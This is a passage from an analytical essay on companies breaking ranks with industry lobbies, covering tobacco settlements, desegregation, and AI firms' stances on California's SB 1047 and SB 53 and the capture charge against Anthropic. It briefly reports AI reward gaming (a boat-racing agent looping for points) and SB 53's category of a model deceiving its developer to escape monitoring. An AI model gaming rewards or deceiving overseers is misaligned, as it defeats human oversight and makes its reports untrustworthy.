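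A second settlement, on 20 March 1997, went much further. Liggett became the first cigarette maker to admit that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. It also promised the states 25% of its pretax profit for 25 years, though Frontline's *1997* notes that Liggett had made a pretax loss the year before, so they could expect little money. The states wanted evidence, and Liggett agreed to hand over internal documents and provide its employees as witnesses against the other companies.

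Before it broke ranks, Liggett had a joint defence agreement with other tobacco companies, and Philip Morris had been paying part of its legal fees, according to Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997). The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reports that Philip Morris declared that the settlement "changes nothing". It also reports that on the day of the announcement, Philip Morris and three other companies obtained a court order in North Carolina to stop Liggett from releasing documents about their joint legal discussions. Industry officials suggested that LeBow was trying to make Liggett attractive to a merger partner, and circulated testimony from 1993 in which he had denied that tobacco was addictive.

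The court order did not stop Liggett from sending the disputed documents to the courts hearing the lawsuits, so that each judge could decide what the states could see. Within a month the larger companies were in settlement talks. In June 1997 they agreed to a $368 billion deal with the states that would also have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited authority over tobacco.

That deal needed legislation, which Congress did not pass. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers instead settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement closed two of the industry's shared organisations, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* points out that the settlement was less ambitious than the 1997 deal, with less money for the states and no role for the FDA.

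The large companies settled 32 months after Liggett's first settlement, but other pressures on them had grown in the meantime. Seventeen more states sued between Liggett's two settlements, and the FDA claimed authority over tobacco in August 1996. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes the change in Philip Morris's tactics in the late 1990s to legal losses and falling public opinion. LeBow himself settled because he expected to lose. The lawsuits were already making an industry settlement likely, and Liggett probably made it happen sooner and cost its rivals more.

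### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris had more to protect than Liggett did. Along with four other cigarette makers, it sued to stop the FDA from regulating tobacco, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in March 2000. Shortly afterwards, Philip Morris began saying publicly that it wanted regulation.

*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, by McDaniel and Malone, uses about 3,000 internal documents to explain why the company supported regulation. Philip Morris wanted to be seen as a normal, responsible business. In its March 2001 polling, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought that some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of the time than from a later Democratic one.

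Its support had conditions. The company did not want the FDA to be able to remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also insisted on keeping a 1965 provision that stopped states from requiring their own warning labels and blocked some lawsuits. When a senator's staff drafted a bill to repeal the provision, the company's chief lobbyist told them the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

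The other large cigarette makers did not follow. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill the "most anti-competitive" one Congress had passed in decades. Competitors expected the law to make it harder for them to win customers from Philip Morris, which sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in late 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*.

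This hostility helped Philip Morris. McDaniel and Malone quote one of its lawyers, who told a congressman that the other companies' opposition would keep people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". A dissenting firm can therefore gain credibility when its rivals attack it, even if the rule it supports would benefit it at their expense.

The Senate passed an FDA bill in 2004 with support from both Philip Morris and leading health charities, but it died in negotiations with the House. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) records that the House passed a similar bill in 2008 and again in April 2009. President Obama signed the law that June, nine years after Philip Morris changed its position. He presented it as a victory over the tobacco companies, though a spokesman for Philip Morris's parent company told The Washington Times (2009) that "we supported this".

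Philip Morris may have influenced the law's contents more than its passage. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticises the law on public health grounds because it prevents states from setting their own standards for tobacco products, and describes such preemption as a key industry strategy. The law's passage also had a simpler explanation, since Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress by 2009.

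### Southern businesses and segregation

The third case involves many businesses rather than one central company. In *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, Luders (2010) uses two kinds of cost to explain why some white businesses gave in to the civil rights movement while others resisted. Disruption costs are what a business loses because of the movement's actions, such as sales lost to a boycott or a sit-in. Concession costs are what it would lose by giving in, such as white customers who would go elsewhere. Together, these costs suggest four typical responses.

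| Disruption costs | Concession costs | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The business accommodates the movement |
| Low | High | It resists |
| High | High | It vacillates, because either choice is expensive |
| Low | Low | It conforms to what others around it do |

A business also has to guess how other people will react. Luders (2012) notes in *Local Struggles* that some white residents fiercely opposed any gains for the movement, while others were cautiously willing to make concessions. The same concession could therefore hurt a business much more in one town than in another.

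In Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963, Black residents boycotted the downtown stores and held mass protests. Sidney Smyer, a property magnate, then led the local business elite in pushing for an agreement to desegregate. "I'm still a segregationist," he said that May, according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*. But the boycott had made segregation too expensive for him, and he probably had less to fear from angry white shoppers than a store owner did.

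Smyer had no industry coalition to resign from. Segregation depended on state and local laws, on the officials who enforced them and on groups such as the Citizens' Councils, which organised economic reprisals against supporters of integration. His dissent did not deprive those officials or groups of significant money.

Wright's *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* reports that desegregation turned out to be extremely good for Southern business, even though most businesses had resisted it because they believed segregation was more profitable. They may have resisted partly because a restaurant that desegregated alone risked losing white customers to one that had not. A law that bound every restaurant removed that risk. This resembles the row in the earlier threshold table where every firm is willing but none will go first, except that many Southern owners did not yet know they would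 benefit.

President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963, and President Johnson signed it on 2 July 1964, fourteen months after the Birmingham agreement. The businesses' change of mind was not the main reason for the law. *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (Andrews and Gaby, 2015) found that most protests targeted local businesses, but that the movement had its influence on national politicians. The same protests pushed Smyer to negotiate and Kennedy to legislate, so the order of events makes Smyer look more influential than he probably was.

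### When dissent spread and what it caused

Dissent spread when the other firms' costs changed, and the first dissenter's example seems to have mattered less. Luders's two costs explain this fairly well outside the South too. By late 1999, Ford had almost nothing to lose by leaving the Global Climate Coalition because the treaty was nearly dead, and activists were making membership embarrassing. The large cigarette makers settled in 1998 because the lawsuits had become more dangerous than a settlement. R.J. Reynolds expected the law to reduce its market share, so it did not follow Philip Morris. But such costs, like political opportunities, are easy to identify in hindsight.

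The climate exits also complicate the prediction that division weakens an opposition, because companies left in the largest numbers after the opposition had won. When Congress took up climate bills again, the opposition rebuilt through other coalitions, whose core members in coal, rail and electricity had never depended on BP. A legal settlement closed the cigarette makers' shared organisations, but R.J. Reynolds went on fighting FDA regulation for another decade.

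The evidence that breaking ranks had an effect is strongest for Liggett. It gave the states documents and witnesses they could not easily have obtained elsewhere, and its rivals went to court the same day to stop it, which suggests they saw a real threat. Browne gave environmentalists a good argument, but the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the other side two months later. An AI developer that endorses a safety bill is more like Browne than Liggett unless it also supplies money or information that the bill's supporters lack.

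## How companies and investors lined up on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies could take sides on three measures: California's SB 1047, a proposed ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws, and California's SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 outright, but that change may not explain the different result.

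### SB 1047

Brice (2024), in Fortune's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, described SB 1047 as the first US bill to require the makers of very large models to test them for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises SB 1047's main duties in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the later bill. Before training a model, a developer needed written safety protocols, strong cybersecurity and a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance.

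The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Business groups already opposed it. That April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

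Anthropic did not support SB 1047 at first either. In a July 2024 letter, it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm occurred. It wanted the law to hold a company responsible after a catastrophe, with the quality of its safety plan counting for or against it. In August, Wiener accepted some of these requests, replacing the agency with a smaller board and restricting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm.

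On 21 August, Amodei wrote favourably to Newsom about the amended bill, without quite endorsing it. He said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still had concerns about parts of the bill.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation and push engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with any risks to national security. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta worried particularly about the bill's effect on models that anyone can download. Among investors, Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator, which funds early-stage start-ups, organised a protest letter from founders.

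Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with SB 1047, said on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

The amendments Anthropic had requested did not satisfy the trade associations. A coalition told Assembly members on 23 August, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair SB 1047. It added that many of its members had already signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several think tanks asked Newsom to veto the bill. In their letter, which the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* reproduces in part, they called the amended bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted".

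The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Although the bill had become milder since its first Senate vote, Senate votes against it rose from one to nine. The lobbying also reached politicians outside the legislature, and KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, later reported that the bill had alarmed prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi.

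In his veto message, Newsom made three main objections. He wrote that the bill could create a "false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

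However, he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He convened a group of experts to propose one.

### The proposed freeze on state laws

Congress nearly blocked state regulation of AI before California finished SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI risked losing funds.

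Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI was changing too fast for anyone to set policy for a decade, and that without a federal law to replace the state ones, nobody would be able to act. He asked Congress instead to require frontier developers to publish their safety policies.

Support for the freeze extended well beyond the AI industry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, an undated sheet that appears to concern this proposal, has 41 entries. They include Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, David Sacks, the US Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations, as well as the Meat Institute, the National Apartment Association and a group of independent oil producers. Google and the venture firm General Catalyst, which is also on the list, had invested in Anthropic but evidently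 did not share its position.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, but that does not make them neutral. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a survey openly critical of the companies, records that OpenAI favoured preemption, as did lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It identifies Anthropic as an opponent of preemption.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because even the freeze's main champion, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted for removal. He did so after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from a five-year compromise she had reached with him.

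Anthropic's dissent can explain very little of this result. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the freeze, and Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and the rights of Nashville's musicians. Republican senators had more reason to listen to their own governors than to an AI company in San Francisco. Still, after Amodei's essay, no one could present the freeze as something every leading developer wanted. The freeze's defeat left California free to legislate.

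Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported on 21 August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were still trying to block state AI laws by pressing the White House and Congress. SB 53 was then three weeks from its final votes.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom's expert group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, which made it hard for the bill's opponents to dismiss the group as a front for the safety movement. The group endorsed no bill, but it recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and submit to independent evaluation, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

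In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these ideas. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for the change. The rewritten bill became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which creates four main duties.

1. Safety frameworks. A large frontier developer must publish a document explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce that risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any significant change within 30 days.

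2. Transparency reports. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses.

3. Incident reports. Every frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. One reportable type of incident is a model that deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

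4. Whistleblower protection. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53 sets no standard that a developer's framework has to meet, so a developer could publish a weak plan and comply. But it must follow whatever it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about its risks. Once a company puts a voluntary promise in its framework, it can therefore face civil penalties for breaking it.

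Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries give the state a way to learn about unreleased models, but the public does not see them. This is an important gap in disclosure because a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

| | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | SB 53, which he signed |
|---|---|---|
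| Before training | Developers need safety protocols, cybersecurity and a full shutdown capability | No specific precautions |
| Before release | Developers assess the model for critical harm and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Developers publish a report; the state cannot block the release |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor assesses compliance | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
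| Updating the law | A new Board of Frontier Models can change which models the law covers | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
| Companies that rent out computing power | They check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duties |

The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly analysed in July was stricter than the one that passed, and required annual outside audits from 2030. On 5 September Wiener removed the audit requirement, limited most reportable incidents to those that had caused harm, and took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions. He also narrowed which developers had to meet the full requirements and cut the maximum penalty. The Assembly's analysts wrote that he made the changes "to address opposition concerns". Politico reported that OpenAI and others appeared to have had input.

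### Who took which side on SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after these amendments and in the last week of the legislative session. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without a legal requirement, companies building more powerful models would be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

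Amodei gave the broadcaster KQED a similar account. He said Anthropic had seen "a good idea at the heart of" SB 1047 but feared its required tests would soon be out of date. He said Anthropic already did what SB 53 required while growing quickly, so other large companies could do the same. He also welcomed the bill's lighter treatment of small companies because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

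Anthropic asked that the bill also require developers to disclose more about their tests and let regulators update the rules. Three days earlier, Wiener had removed a provision that let the attorney general make some such updates. If Anthropic had cared only about avoiding burdens, it would have had little reason to request these additions, though a company can safely request changes it doesn't expect to get.

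The trade associations remained opposed, to varying degrees. The Consumer Technology Association argued that SB 53 and similar bills would drive investment and jobs to places with lighter rules, according to the NBC News report *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*. Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* called Anthropic's support a "rare and major win" against this lobbying.

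The legislature's two lists of supporters and opponents on SB 53 differ. The Assembly's analysis of 11 September includes Anthropic as a supporter and Chamber of Progress as an opponent. Neither appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), whose lists staff had verified two days earlier. The Senate's staff listed TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce simply as opponents, while the Assembly's listed them under "oppose unless amended". Timing is the most likely reason, since the Assembly's analysts warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

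No frontier developer appears on either list as a registered opponent of SB 53, although OpenAI, Google and Meta had all objected to SB 1047 under their own names in 2024.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 indirectly. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom without naming the bill and warned that a patchwork of state rules could burden start-ups. He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. *AI companies policy advocacy* counts the letter as opposition to SB 53 and calls it deceitful. Counting it as opposition seems fair, because SB 53 was the obvious target at the time.

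The final law includes a limited version of Lehane's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting incidents if that rule is at least as strict as California's.

Meta changed its tone after Newsom signed SB 53. A spokesperson said that the company supported "balanced AI regulation" and called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A company risks little by praising a law that has already passed, and the praise came too late to help SB 53. Meta also still favoured preempting state laws.

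The California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047 beyond repair in 2024 but took a softer position on SB 53. In September 2025, before the vote, it wrote to Wiener with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association to thank him for "meaningful improvements" to the bill and ask for more. The three associations wanted 60 days for companies to correct a violation before the state could penalise it, fewer reports on internal models, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also objected that the bill focused on large companies, when small ones such as China's DeepSeek could build dangerous models too.

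In their letter, the associations attribute this softening to the amendments. Anthropic's dissent could also have weakened the opposition, but other groups, such as the Consumer Technology Association, knew of its endorsement too and said nothing conciliatory about the bill.

### Anthropic's membership of opposing associations

TechNet, an association that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and later SB 53, announced in June 2024 that Anthropic had joined. OpenAI also joined, and executives from Google and Amazon sit on TechNet's executive council. It is unclear whether Anthropic was still a member in September 2025. If it was, its dues were helping to pay for lobbying against its public position.

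Anthropic also belonged to the Information Technology Industry Council, one of the groups on the Senate Commerce Committee's list, though it may have joined after the fight over the freeze. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic left in September 2026 because the council was trying to block three bills restricting exports of advanced chips. So Anthropic was willing to quit an association over policy, but this dispute was about chips and came a year after SB 53.

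Membership in an industry association is weak evidence of what a company wants. Chamber of Progress has Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as members, but its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, according to the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. Google might have opposed SB 53, or just let an association it supports oppose it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's membership in TechNet.

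Even so, Anthropic had been partly tied to the opposition through its membership of TechNet, one of the opposition's organisations, though it had never shared the opposition's views on safety laws. Its break in September 2025 was therefore one of stated positions, and there is no sign that any association lost money or staff because of it.

### Positions up to September 2025

The table records what each company said or did under its own name. "Silent" means the company was not on the official lists and took no prominent public position.

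| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Ten-year freeze on state laws (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | Oppose | Support |
| OpenAI | Oppose | Not on the Senate committee's list, but favoured preemption | Opposed indirectly, in a letter that did not name the bill |
| Google | Oppose | Support | Silent |
| Meta | Oppose | Support | Not on the official lists; praised it after passage |
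| Microsoft | Silent | Not on the Senate committee's list; lobbyists acting for it backed preemption | Silent |
| xAI | Support, through Musk | Silent | Silent |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Support | Not on the official lists; belonged to Chamber of Progress, which opposed it |

The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was that open opposition from developers nearly disappeared. Support, however, did not grow before the vote on SB 53. Musk backed SB 1047 and Anthropic gave it a qualified endorsement, while Anthropic was the only frontier developer to support SB 53.

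### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The final Senate votes on the two bills were almost identical, at 30 to 9 for SB 1047 and 29 to 8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had also passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, but that was before Wiener added the transparency duties, so that vote is weak evidence of support for them. SB 53 did better than SB 1047 in the Assembly, with 59 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), compared with 48.

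Anthropic's endorsement may have brought in a few of those extra Assembly members, though the milder bill would probably have attracted them anyway. SB 53 did not need them, since SB 1047 had passed comfortably with fewer. Governor Newsom's decision changed the outcome, so Anthropic's influence is best judged by looking at what changed for him.

The biggest change was in the bill. SB 53 could not block a model's release, required no audits and created no new regulator. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the days before the bill was signed, Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that it imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI and only made existing voluntary commitments binding. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce had cited voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate. Wiener wrote similar commitments into law, which made it difficult for the companies that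 had made them to call the requirements unworkable.

Anthropic's example was also less valuable because other companies were already doing much of what the bill required. Anthropic noted in its letter of support that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft followed similar practices.

Newsom had chosen the expert group's leaders and asked them for a workable approach, so vetoing a bill built on their recommendations would have meant rejecting his own process. The group also answered his complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis.

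Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the same computing threshold. It also added a revenue test for the heavier duties, although the experts had cautioned against customary thresholds based on a company's characteristics. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he cared less about the size of the models than about what the law would make companies do and how strongly they would resist it.

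Anthropic's endorsement could have given Newsom political cover against that resistance, and KQED wrote at the time that it might help convince him. He had no comparable cover in 2024. Amodei's letter was hedged, and Musk was a poor ally for a Democratic governor because he had endorsed Donald Trump for president that July.

But there is little evidence that the political cover from Anthropic's support was decisive. When Newsom announced that he had signed SB 53, he said it balanced protecting communities with growing the AI industry. KQED's report on the signing does not quote him on Anthropic's support. The vote was not close, and Wiener had already weakened the bill to meet critics' objections.

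Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also came too late to influence the decision to pursue a milder law than SB 1047, though it could still have influenced the final votes and the signature. Newsom convened the experts a year before the endorsement. They reported in June, Wiener rewrote the bill in July and narrowed it on 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed it after that.

A better argument for Anthropic's influence concerns the content of the bill. Anthropic had been pressing for less prescriptive rules since July 2024, and Amodei had proposed a national disclosure law a month before Wiener added similar duties to SB 53. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said after the signing that the company had worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table". If so, Anthropic helped narrow SB 53 enough to make it acceptable, and treating the endorsement and the narrower bill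 as wholly separate causes understates its role. But Clark had an interest in claiming credit, and the expert group had also arrived at disclosure. OpenAI, which did not support the bill, apparently influenced its final form as well.

SB 53's narrower scope probably explains most of why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. The bill dropped the provisions companies had fought hardest, and no frontier developer then opposed it by name. The expert group explains much of the rest, because it gave Newsom a reason to treat the milder approach as his own. Anthropic's public endorsement made the signature easier, but SB 53 would probably have become law without it.

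## The charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulators

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a company's interest rather than the public's. Other investors had made much the same charge in 2023, mainly against OpenAI. The charge continued after Sacks's time as AI czar ended, and by September 2026 writers on the left were making a version of it too.

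### The charge before Anthropic

Critics of AI regulation took the terms "bootleggers" and "Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He had assumed that companies disliked costly rules, but found that some feared he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Dwight Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have won a ban without the Baptists' moral case.

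The theory does not imply that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol or that the two groups conspired. It also applies to people who want fewer rules. Yandle noted that both regulation and regulatory reform relieve some people and burden others.

Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI that June. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called fear of AI a moral panic, the people who spread it Baptists, and those who took advantage of it bootleggers. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software.

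Yandle's Baptists are sincere, but in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen also questioned the motives of AI's Baptists because he thought their position was extreme and impossible to test. This changes the theory a lot, since it leaves hardly anyone who can argue for regulation in good faith. Andreessen also discussed Washington's Baptists and bootleggers on a podcast, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*. Sriram Krishnan, one of the hosts, later joined the White House and took part in the attack on Anthropic.

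Three weeks before Andreessen's essay, Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful AI. Licensing is a classic means of regulatory capture because a new company cannot sell anything until the government approves it. Many start-up founders and open-source developers suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out new competitors. Altman replied that the rules should apply only above a high level of capability and leave small companies alone. After OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, the suspicion shifted to Anthropic, the developer most supportive of regulation.

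### The exchange of October 2025

In May 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reported that White House officials had complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of former Biden staff, though the company also employed people who had worked for Republicans. The officials also disliked Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That summer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

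On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In it he compares people today to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark says that people who look closely at advanced AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

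Clark's evidence came partly from Anthropic's own products. Its Sonnet 4.5 model, released the month before, showed more signs of "situational awareness", sometimes acting as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI systems were also starting to write significant parts of the code that developers use to train their successors. Clark also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. A program learning a boat-racing game kept circling back to collect the same points, setting its boat on fire each time, and never finished the race. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because developers train them towards a score that only roughly matches what people want.

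Clark calls himself an optimist about the technology and also "deeply afraid", but his proposals are mild. He wants companies to listen to the public, and the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and the behaviour of their models. He does not mention SB 53, licences or limits on competitors. But he also writes that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that some crisis will surely come. A reader who already distrusts Anthropic could take this as a plan to exploit a crisis, although Clark is arguing that disclosure rules should be in place before one happens.

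Sacks responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". In *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, the columnist Dave Lee (2025) saw this as a sign of frustration that had been building for months.

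Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules now could prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he believes the nuclear industry suffered. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* quotes his reply to Sacks on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation.

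*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose laws on the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised other labs for disregarding safety, apparently referring to Musk's xAI.

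Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against President Trump, and Musk agreed. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Sacks then accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. He denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. The exchange did not address whether SB 53 would hurt anyone.

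### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei answered a week after Sacks's post, without naming him, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). The statement responds to six accusations, some of which critics had only implied.

| Accusation | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is hostile to the Trump administration | It has a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, offers Claude to federal agencies for $1 and praised Trump's AI Action Plan |
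| It hires Democrats | It hires from both parties, and its advisory council includes former senior Trump officials |
| It wants a patchwork of state laws | It prefers a national standard, and opposed the ten-year freeze because the freeze offered no federal alternative |
| It wants to harm start-ups | SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million; Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption, and tens of thousands of start-ups are its customers |
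| State laws help China | Selling advanced chips to China is the real danger; Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control |
| Claude has a political bias | The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found Claude less biased than most rivals, though no model is perfectly balanced |

His answer on start-ups matters most. It slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, but this makes little practical difference because few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model.

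Amodei's point about customers only partly answers the charge. Anthropic would be foolish to hurt start-ups that pay it to build apps on Claude, but it could gain from the failure of start-ups that train their own models and compete with it. Sacks spoke of the "startup ecosystem" as a whole, which made it easy for Amodei to discuss the customers and leave out the competitors.

Amodei also said very little about whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI, though "fear-mongering" was central to the accusation. He said much more about Anthropic's good relations with the administration.

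### Four claims in two sentences

Sacks's post made four claims: that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers, that it does so for gain, that it caused the wave of state bills, and that those bills harm start-ups. Any of them could be true without the others.

Sacks had given his main evidence of exaggeration two months earlier. He wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five American companies were competing vigorously and no model had pulled ahead of the rest, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). This was good evidence against the feared scenario in which a single AI system improves so quickly that nobody can catch up. But five competing companies can cause a disaster as easily as one, so it had little bearing on engineered pandemics or loss of control.

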